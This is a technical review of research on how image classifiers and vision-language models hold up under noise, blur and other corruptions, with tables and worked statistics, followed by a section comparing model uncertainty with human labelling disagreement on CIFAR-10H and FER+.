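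The most surprising result was that networks trained on one kind of noise did poorly on another that looks similar. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, here up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels, here 20%, black or white and leaves the rest alone. Both look like grain to a person, and the typical change per pixel is almost the same, about 0.20 for uniform noise and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing, and the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure people on salt-and-pepper noise, but judged from informal comparisons that people would probably do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

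Training these networks on a wider range of images did little to help them recognise images with salt-and-pepper noise unless the training images included that noise. The network trained on uniform noise alone recognised only 8.1% of ordinary colour photographs. A network trained half on colour photographs and half on uniform noise scored 97.9% on colour photographs and 84.6% on uniform noise, but still only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. Even a network trained on eight kinds of image, including uniform noise, reached only 13.6% on salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 78.6% for a network that had salt-and-pepper noise in its training mix.

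Training on one distortion sometimes improved accuracy on another. Training on blur raised accuracy at low contrast from 13.1% to 39.8%, but lowered accuracy on images reduced to fine detail from 18.9% to 11.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distorted images is not enough by itself, because the possible distortions are unlimited.

### Blur carries over in part

Two years earlier, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich had reported a less drastic pattern in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016). They took VGG-16, which had been trained on sharp photographs, and trained it for three more passes through ImageNet with blurred images. The table shows how often the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

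| Test images | No extra training | Sharp + defocus of four strengths | Sharp + camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus improved accuracy on camera shake, and vice versa. Training on camera shake also improved accuracy on horizontal motion, but training on defocus slightly reduced it. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it in only one. Camera shake follows irregular paths in many directions, which may be why training on it helps with more kinds of blur.

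Later robustness papers, including the AugMix paper described below, cite this experiment as evidence that networks trained on some blurs can fail on others. That is true of defocus and horizontal motion, but camera shake is an exception.

The last column of the table shows the risk of training only on the expected corruption. The network trained only on strong defocus was 1.4 points more accurate on it than the network trained on a mixture, but it could no longer recognise sharp photographs. When Vasiljevic and colleagues mixed sharp images with images under the same strong defocus, accuracy was 91.0% on the sharp images and 87.9% on the defocused ones.

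### Coarse patterns and fine patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why training on one corruption can make a network worse at handling another by examining the sizes of the patterns that each corruption disturbs. Fourier analysis writes any image as a sum of striped patterns, from very wide stripes to very narrow ones. The wide stripes represent coarse structure, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and the narrow ones represent fine structure, such as fur, edges and grain.

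A row of four pixels is enough to show the idea:

(8, 6, 4, 2) = 5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, 1, −1, −1) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1).

The first term is the average brightness, the second is a coarse pattern of strength 2, and the third is a fine pattern of strength 1. A crude blur that averages each pair of neighbours gives (7, 7, 3, 3), which removes the fine pattern and leaves the coarse one unchanged.

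In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Gaussian noise adds equal amounts of every pattern, so it obscures the weak fine patterns first. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the coarse patterns. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine patterns, which are no longer informative, and more on coarse ones, so it performs worse when fog or low contrast changes the coarse patterns.

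To test this, they trained networks with and without Gaussian noise of random strength. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and on 12 of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, averaging the results over five severity levels.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: ordinary training | CIFAR-10-C: noise training | ImageNet-C: ordinary training | ImageNet-C: noise training |
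|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 42.1% | 67.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

The gains and losses from noise training are large enough to affect the choice of network. It is well worth using for a camera in a dark warehouse, where images are noisy, but on a foggy road it could do harm, since it nearly triples the error on foggy CIFAR-10-C images, from 10% to 28%. Despite this loss, mean accuracy over the CIFAR-10-C corruptions rose from 77% to 83%. The mean corruption error, computed here with the ordinary network as the baseline, fell only from 100 to 98, because it gives more weight to losses on corruptions that the baseline handled well.

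In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues left out the noise and trained a network behind a filter that removes fine patterns from every image. On CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74% under shot noise, but fell from 90% to 82% under fog and from 82% to 69% under changed contrast. On ImageNet-C, a filter that removes the coarsest patterns had the reverse effect, raising accuracy from 57% to 65% under fog and lowering it from 43% to 38% under shot noise. Since the filters change only which patterns reach the network, this is good evidence that reliance on coarse or fine patterns causes at least part of the trade-off.

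Training with coarse noise does not seem to protect a network against fog, even though ignoring fine patterns may protect it against noise. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the benchmark's fog, and accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to do without fine patterns but not without coarse ones, which make up most of a photograph. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise treats robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve by altering the training images.

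Pattern size also cannot explain the result of Geirhos and colleagues. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both change each pixel independently, so both spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns, and training on one should help with the other. Yin and colleagues did find a similar transfer, in which training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise, by more than 25 points. The results may differ because Geirhos and colleagues used a harder test. They cut the contrast of every photograph to 30% before adding noise, which made the picture much fainter, and their ordinary network was already at chance. That would leave less room for partial transfer, but neither study varied the contrast to test this.

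### AugMix: many mild changes at once

If each corruption in training has side effects, one response is to use a wide variety of changes so that no single one dominates. Altering training images is called data augmentation. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple augmentation recipe that uses operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of tones). To keep the test fair, the recipe excludes noise, blur, contrast, brightness and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C.

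For each training photograph, the program does the following:

1. It makes three altered copies, each by applying one to three randomly chosen operations in a row, at random strengths.
2. It averages the three copies, pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the result with the original photograph, again in a random proportion.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 to get a second, different version.

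Suppose the three copies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original makes up 40% of the final blend. The copies then contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Including the original keeps the blend close to it, whereas a long series of operations soon makes a photograph unrecognisable.

The network then processes the original and both altered versions, which gives three sets of probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

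L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original with label y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement among the three sets. With M as their average,

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ],

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the network gives identical probabilities for all three images. The term therefore penalises a network that says "fox" with 90% confidence for the original and 50% for a slightly rotated version, even if "fox" is the top answer both times.

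With this training, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P fell from 57.2 to 37.4. Its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Error decreased on all 15 corruptions, including fog (75 to 67) and contrast (79 to 58), so there was no trade-off between noise and fog. The baseline is about four points worse than the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but a 12-point drop within one paper is still good evidence that the training helps.

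To see which ingredients matter, Hendrycks and colleagues removed them in turn and measured the average error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random series of operations per image | 17.0% |
| The same, with the penalty for disagreement | 14.7% |
| Blended images, without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Blended images and the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random variety alone accounts for about ten of the sixteen points gained. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) later added striped patterns to the operations and found that the resulting network was much less sensitive to stripes of every width. This is not surprising, since training and testing both used stripes.

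### Do the gains depend on the benchmark?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving the test corruptions out of training is not a sufficient safeguard. AugMix averages shifted copies of a photograph, and the result looks like motion blur even though AugMix never applies a blur. When Mintun and colleagues trained each network on a single type of operation, geometric operations such as shifting clearly improved accuracy under motion blur, but colour operations did not.

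They then devised a measure of how closely a training scheme resembles a corruption. A trained network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers. For any alteration t, let f(t) be the average change that t causes in this list. The distance between a scheme A and a corruption C is

d(A, C) = min ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the scheme's alterations and the mean is over examples of the corruption. The minimum means that one close match is enough, even if the scheme produces it rarely. This fits how networks behaved in a trial with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

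Mintun and colleagues trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, ranking the combinations by distance agreed well with ranking them by error (a rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

This result also explains why leaving one corruption out can be too easy a test. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could program except one, then tested them on the missing one. Accuracy was at least 85% for each of the 13 corruptions tested. But the training data still included similar corruptions, such as speckle noise when shot noise was left out, or several other blurs when defocus blur was left out.

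Mintun and colleagues built a stricter test, ImageNet-C-bar, by writing 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. The ten include sparkles, waves, and checkerboards that hide parts of the picture. Their severities make the benchmark about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 after different kinds of training.

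| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (operations tuned for clean accuracy) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score about equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 12%. Patch Gaussian uses only noise, and three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise. A fourth, glass blur, acts much like noise because it shuffles pixels.

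Every method in the table still beat ordinary training on average, and the broadest combination, which adds images distorted by another network (DeepAugment) to AugMix, gained the most. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many irrelevant operations to a scheme does little harm as long as a relevant one is present, so variety improves the odds that something in training will resemble the next corruption. This makes them optimistic about augmentation, provided that researchers hold back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The average gain depends, however, on which corruptions are tested. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error under one wave pattern by 31 points, but under dark "inverse sparkles" by only about 2.

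Networks whose robustness did not come from augmentation did not show the same loss. A ResNeXt-101 first trained on a large collection of loosely labelled photographs had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did slightly better on the new corruptions, with an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. Broad training data may therefore produce gains that depend less on the benchmark, although these networks also differ from ResNet-50 in size and design. The much lower ImageNet-C errors of recent pretrained networks such as DINOv3 are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, since their training photographs may include similar corruptions.

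## Vision-language models under 133 kinds of image degradation

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of open models, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the question as one sequence and writes the answer.

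A vision-language model can draw its answers from the image or from what it learned from text. When asked the colour of the bananas in a blurred photograph, for example, it can reply "yellow" because of what it learned from text. A corruption test therefore has to separate what the image contributes from what the model could have guessed without it.

### How the benchmark works

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini built *VLM-RobustBench* in March 2026. It applies 42 corruptions at three severities (low, mid and high) and seven changes that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The 42 corruptions cover the types in ImageNet-C and add rotation, hidden regions, colour shifts, resizing and printed text, among others. The seven changes include flips, inverted colours and greyscale.

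The images come with multiple-choice questions from two collections. The 869 from MMBench are mostly about what the picture shows. The 532 from MMMU-Pro are professional-level questions in subjects from science to art, with ten options each. The researchers tested 11 open models, whose weights anyone can download, from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main results cover the nine that replied with a single letter. The other two are versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

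### Which changes did the most harm

The table gives the average loss of accuracy over those nine models, in percentage points.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
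| Darkening, high | 1.6 | not given |

The strongest upsampling was the worst setting on MMBench for every model, and Molmo2-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, lost 34 points. A vertical flip did more harm on average than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. High darkening leaves only a tenth of the original brightness, yet it lowered scores by 1.6 points, far less than a mild glass blur did. The 1.6 figure may be too low, since the appendix lists a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, but even that is about half the loss from the blur.

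The losses from flips and inverted colours are hard to interpret because the benchmark keeps the original questions and answers. A horizontal flip moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right, and inverting the colours turns a red bus cyan, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly is marked wrong. Some of the loss therefore comes from incorrect labels, and *VLM-RobustBench* does not give separate scores for questions that depend on direction or colour.

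Large losses were more common at higher severity. On MMBench, 7% of the results at low severity were losses of more than three points, compared with 18% at mid and 45% at high. Saxena and colleagues' claim that visible severity is a weak predictor of harm is more convincing when applied to comparisons between different corruptions, since a badly darkened picture will not necessarily cause more errors than a slightly blurred one.

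### Who decides what counts as mild?

Comparing "high" darkening with "low" blur assumes that the severity labels are comparable across corruptions. The researchers set the levels by eye, much as the designers of ImageNet-C did, and report no ratings by other people. Their strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, half the typical change per pixel in the uniform noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. The apparent tolerance of noise disappears when the noise is stronger. In tests by Parikh and colleagues, noise at severity 5 lowered the MMBench accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL, an older model, from 83.1% to 54.7%.

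Low light can also greatly reduce a model's score. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of more than 30 points for a Gemma model on CV-Bench, another set of questions about images.

Glass blur did less harm as its severity rose. The average losses at low, mid and high severity were 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points for the Qwen family, and 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 for InternVL. *VLM-RobustBench* treats this as evidence that models and people find different images difficult. The pattern may instead come from how severity was set. Glass blur both shuffles nearby pixels and blurs the picture, and the parameter list shows only the width of the blur changing with severity. A wider blur would smooth over the jagged pattern that the shuffling leaves, so images at the "low" setting may be the most jagged of the three.

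### Is spatial layout the weak point?

Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that the fragility comes from dividing images into patches. During training, the encoder learns what normal patches look like. Darkening changes the values in a patch but leaves edges where they were. Elastic distortion bends the edges, and resampling (computing new pixels from old ones when an image changes size) alters the fine texture, so the patch no longer resembles those from training and the encoder passes misleading numbers to the language model.

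The results only partly fit the idea that the models are generally sensitive to changes in layout. Nine spatial or resampling corruptions account for about two thirds of the losses above ten points on MMBench, and for all such losses on MMMU-Pro. But rotation by 30 degrees, which moves nearly every edge in the picture, is not among the five worst high-severity corruptions for any model on MMBench. Solarisation, which inverts only the brighter tones and moves nothing, is among the five worst for six of the nine models.

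Enlarging a picture removes no information, so the harm from upsampling needs a separate explanation. The parameter list gives only the scale factor, which is 6 at high severity. The harm may come from a later step, for example if the program crops the enlarged picture or the model shrinks it to fit its input size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that how a model handles image size matters for blur too, since an encoder with a fixed input size may lose fine detail that one working at several scales keeps. To test the patch explanation, researchers would have to vary the encoder and hold the rest of the model constant, which the benchmark does not do.

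### Visual gain: how much the image was worth

The same corruption cost much less on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but this does not mean that the models handled it better. They had less to lose, because the image contributed less to their answers. Visual gain measures that contribution:

VG = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image.

It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Dividing the loss from a corruption by the visual gain gives the relative corruption error:

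RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the corruption) / VG × 100%.

An RCE of 0% means the corruption did no harm, and 100% means it removed the whole benefit of having an image. Above 100%, the model would have done better with no image at all. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that a model called LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with normal images. Without images it answered "no" every time and got 50%, so its visual gain was 44 points. Under the heavier of two levels of black masking it scored 78%, a loss of 16 of those 44 points, which is an RCE of 36%.

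On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% with none, a visual gain of 7.1 points. High upsampling and high elastic distortion each lowered its score by 7.4 points to 24.1%, giving an RCE of 7.4 / 7.1, or 104%. The model did worse with these corrupted images than with no image, and *VLM-RobustBench* calls such corruptions "truly adversarial".

The model probably got only one more question right with no image than with the distorted one. The published percentages do not fit a sample of 532, because no whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to 31.5%. A sample of 324 fits both that score, with 102 correct answers, and the other MMMU-Pro scores. If the sample was 324, the model got 79 questions right with no image and 78 with the distorted one. The two corruptions seem to have made the image useless to this model, but there is no good evidence that they made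 the model perform worse than it did with no image.

A small loss can also mean that the model was hardly using the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that many answers stayed the same through seven levels of increasing blur, and that most of these unchanged answers were counted as correct. On MMMU-Pro, Molmo2-8B lost less than 0.1 points on average over the 133 settings, but its visual gain was only 7.4 points. The MMBench results are more useful than the MMMU-Pro results for a developer choosing a model to inspect photographs.

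### How much could be chance

Small samples make some of these numbers uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 1.1 percentage points for a model scoring 88% on 869 questions and 2.0 points for one scoring 31.5% on 532. If the second sample contained only 324 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

A loss compares two runs on the same questions, so its error depends only on the answers whose correctness changed. If a share a went from right to wrong and a share b from wrong to right, the standard error is

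√( (a + b − (a − b)²) / n ).

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.6% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original image but incorrectly under mild glass blur. The reverse happened on about 2.4%. The net loss of 8.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Each model's worst loss needs more caution because it is the largest of 133 results. At low severity on MMMU-Pro, about 2.2% of answers became wrong and 1.7% became right, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points with 324 questions. Even if all 133 settings were harmless, chance alone would produce a largest apparent loss of around 3 points. The worst losses on MMBench, 26 to 34 points, are far larger than that, but the 5.6 points that both Molmo2 models lost on MMMU-Pro are less certain.

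Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro rose in 74% of the corruption settings, but chance is also a better explanation for this than any real benefit from corruption. The average gain was only about 0.5 points, which is fewer than two of the 324 questions. Every corrupted score is compared with the same clean run, so if the model was unlucky on two questions in that run, nearly all the corruptions would look helpful.

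*VLM-RobustBench* also reports that harm failed to rise steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues argue that this reflects true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make the results repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions happen to be in the sample. Three unequal losses can come in six orders, and only one rises steadily, so a corruption with no real effect would usually break the pattern by chance. On MMMU-Pro, where most losses are under a point, chance may explain many of the failures to rise steadily.

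### Larger models and models that reason

Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the loss. Qwen3-VL-4B lost an average of 1.9 points on MMBench, compared with 2.7 for InternVL3.5-14B and 2.8 for Gemma-3-12B. Within families, larger models usually lost slightly less. A tenfold increase in weights went with a loss 0.4 to 1.7 points smaller in five of the six comparisons, each based on only two or three models. The exception was Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, where the loss grew by 3 points. Its 30-billion-weight model had a visual gain of 17.0 points, compared with 7.1 for the smallest, so it had more accuracy to lose. It also uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time, which makes it a poor test of the effect of size.

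Reasoning raised accuracy, but the gain shrank when images were degraded. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Over all 133 settings, the reasoning version lost an average of 3.8 points and the direct version about 0.5, so the reasoning version was still well ahead on the typical corrupted image. Under high upsampling, however, the reasoning version fell to 26.9% and the direct one to 26.3%. Long reasoning seems to have helped only when the image still contained enough usable information. Prompting the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to think step by step had a similar but weaker effect, with 42.0% on clean images and an average loss of 3.1 points.

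### Answers that change in both directions

The drop in accuracy understates how many answers corruption changes, because corruption also turns some wrong answers into right ones. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted changes in both directions. It tested 13 open models on 849 questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. Its table of outcomes covers all models and settings.

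| | Right on the corrupted image | Wrong on the corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.8% | 43.2% |

The average loss is 7.2 points, but 16.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Individual models lost between 4.0 points (Falcon2, which was weak on clean images) and 11.5 points (Qwen2.5-VL, which was the best on them). A larger share of answers changed than in *VLM-RobustBench*, where high severity on MMBench turned 6.3% of answers wrong and 1.8% right. One reason is that Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and selected mainly those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. They present the result as a diagnostic test, not as an estimate of how often models fail in use.

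They also looked at the probability assigned to each option. For one question, let

C = | 1[correct] − confidence |,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence has C = 0.1, and a wrong one with 90% confidence has C = 0.9. Among answers that stayed right, corruption raised C by 0.019 on average, which means that confidence fell by about 2 points. An operator who monitors confidence would get little warning from a change that small. In Gemma 3, answers that became wrong and stayed wrong as severity increased tended to gain certainty, so confidence could even mislead.

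### Training a model to repair its own patches

Ordinary training scores a vision-language model only on its written answers, so it doesn't directly correct the patch information inside the language model. Parikh and colleagues add a direct correction with a method called latent denoising. During training, they mix random noise into the lists of numbers that represent about 10% of the patches and replace another 2% with a blank marker. A small extra network must then recover the clean values from a middle layer of the language model. They remove this network after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

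The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL on MMBench, with the corruptions at severity 5. Both versions received the same additional training data.

| Images | Without latent denoising | With latent denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| Noise | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Blur | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Weather | 69.1% | 71.1% |
| Digital | 63.5% | 67.4% |

The method improved every corrupted score on all 11 question sets in the comparison, but the gains are small relative to the damage. Noise lowered the ordinary version's score by 28.4 points and the repaired version's by 26.8, so nearly half of the 3-point gain under noise was also present on clean images. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, noise lowered the score by 47.7 points without the method and 47.2 with it. The four groups of corruption follow ImageNet-C, which has no flips or upsampling, so it is unknown whether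 the method helps against those.

### Closed models

The March version of the benchmark left out closed models, which companies offer only as a service. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It again finds that how severe a degradation looks only weakly predicts how much it harms performance. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so other studies better show how larger closed systems perform.

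Sui and colleagues tested two closed models on 100 of their questions. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points and Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 8.4, both in the middle of the range for open models. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 newer systems that process text, images and sound. Noise in the images lowered the scores of the six closed systems by 11.6 points on average and those of the eight open systems by 11.3. Closed systems had an advantage on easier corruptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score even rose under five kinds of visual change, although according to the study, such gains may have other causes for some corruptions.

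Models are also poor at predicting how much accuracy they will lose. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models three example questions with images at a given level of degradation and prompted them to predict their accuracy. For nearly every open model, the average loss of the other open models predicted its loss better than the model itself did. Closed models predicted their losses better than open ones did, but no better than that average. This fits the finding in *VLM-RobustBench* that the largest failures are mostly shared by all the models tested. An operator who can't test a new model on blurred or resized images would get a better estimate from other models' results on such images than from asking the model.

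## Ambiguous images: human disagreement and model confidence

A corrupted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers can score a network against the original label. Competent people label an ambiguous image differently, and a single label hides their disagreement. Researchers therefore ask many people to label the same image and keep all the answers. Using two datasets made this way, CIFAR-10H and FER+, they can check whether networks have low confidence on the same images that people disagree about.

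### Collecting many labels for one image

CIFAR-10H adds human labels to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and each show one of ten things, such as a cat or a truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, chose such small images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. They recruited 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker labeled 200 images for $1.50, with no time limit. Every 20 trials, an obvious image served as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 labels, an average of 51 per image.

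FER+ contains about 35,000 small greyscale pictures of faces, which people sorted into eight emotions. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the labels were collected. The researchers at first stopped collecting labels for a face as soon as two people agreed, but the quality was poor, so they asked ten people about every face. The majority label from three people matched the majority of all ten for only 46% of faces, compared with about 67% for five people and just over 80% for seven. One or two labels per face therefore give little idea of what most people would say.

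The human label distribution of an image is the share of people who chose each label. If six people call a face sad and four call it neutral, the distribution is 60% sad and 40% neutral.

### How much do people disagree?

Entropy turns a label distribution into a single measure of disagreement:

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ p(i) log p(i),

where p(i) is the share of people who chose label i and K is the number of labels on offer. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all the labels. For the 60/40 face, with eight emotions,

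H = (0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916) / 2.079 = 0.32.

Of the people who saw this face, 60% answered "sadness" and 40% "neutral", so any single answer differs from the one given by at least 40% of them.

This may not be the limit on accuracy for the half-hidden fox, because votes record what people see, which may differ from what is there. Even if 40% of people mistake a blurry cat for a dog, the photo is still of a cat, and a network that picks up details people miss could be right every time. For the expression on a stranger's face, there is usually no independent record of the right answer, so the votes are the only standard available.

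People disagree far more about faces than about small pictures of animals and vehicles. The average entropy of their votes is 0.247 for the faces in the FER+ test set and 0.075 for the images in CIFAR-10H. For example, a face has an entropy of 0.24 when eight people choose one label and two choose another, while a CIFAR-10 image has an entropy of 0.07 or 0.08 when two of 51 people disagree with the rest.

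### Are networks unsure about the same images?

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared these votes with the outputs of eight networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3). They trained the networks on one label per image, using the original label for CIFAR-10 and the majority vote for FER+. They measured a network's uncertainty by its confidence and by the entropy of its probabilities, calculated with the formula above.

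They then computed the rank correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement. It is 1 if sorting the images by either measure gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Depending on the network, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks gave 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

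Singh and Pakrashi also tested whether disagreement among the networks could indicate disagreement among people. Networks with similar accuracy can behave differently on the same image (the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described), and they might do so on the same images that divide people. Singh and Pakrashi treated each network's answer as a vote and calculated the entropy of the eight votes. Its correlation with human disagreement was 0.32 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 on FER+, both lower than for the averaged entropies. One reason is that all eight networks agreed on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, so those images all have a vote entropy of zero.

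The table sorts the FER+ test faces by whether the people and the networks were unanimous.

| | All eight networks agree | Networks disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All people agree** | 815 (22.8%) | 186 (5.2%) | 1,001 (28.0%) |
| **People disagree** | 1,195 (33.5%) | 1,376 (38.5%) | 2,571 (72.0%) |
| **Total** | 2,010 (56.3%) | 1,562 (43.7%) | 3,572 |

Singh and Pakrashi worry most about the 33.5% of faces on which people disagreed but the networks agreed. An automated system that refers images to a person only when its networks disagree would classify all of these faces without human review. On CIFAR-10H, such cases make up 50.4% of the images.

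### Fifty-one people and eight networks

Unanimity is harder to reach among 51 people than among eight networks, which makes the 50.4% figure much less alarming than it sounds. Suppose every image is perfectly clear, but each voter has a 1% chance of slipping, for example by clicking on the wrong label. The chance of at least one dissenting vote is then 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%, for 51 voters, but only 8% for eight.

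| Slip rate | 8 voters | 10 voters | 51 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| 2% | 15% | 18% | 64% |

People disagreed on 64.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and networks on 16.5%. A slip rate of 2% would produce almost exactly this much disagreement even if no image were ambiguous. If people's slips were unrelated to the networks', people would disagree with each other while the networks agreed on about 55% of the images, slightly more than the 50.4% observed.

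Slips explain only part of the disagreement, though. A 2% slip rate would produce an average entropy of about 0.04, roughly half the real figure. People also tend to confuse deer with horses and cats with dogs, whereas random slips would be spread over all the labels. So some of the images are certainly ambiguous, but 50.4% is a poor estimate of how many the networks missed. Singh and Pakrashi themselves observe that most of the disputed images have an entropy well below the average of 0.075, which usually means that one person in 51 disagreed. A fairer test would draw eight human votes per image at random and compare them with the eight networks' predictions.

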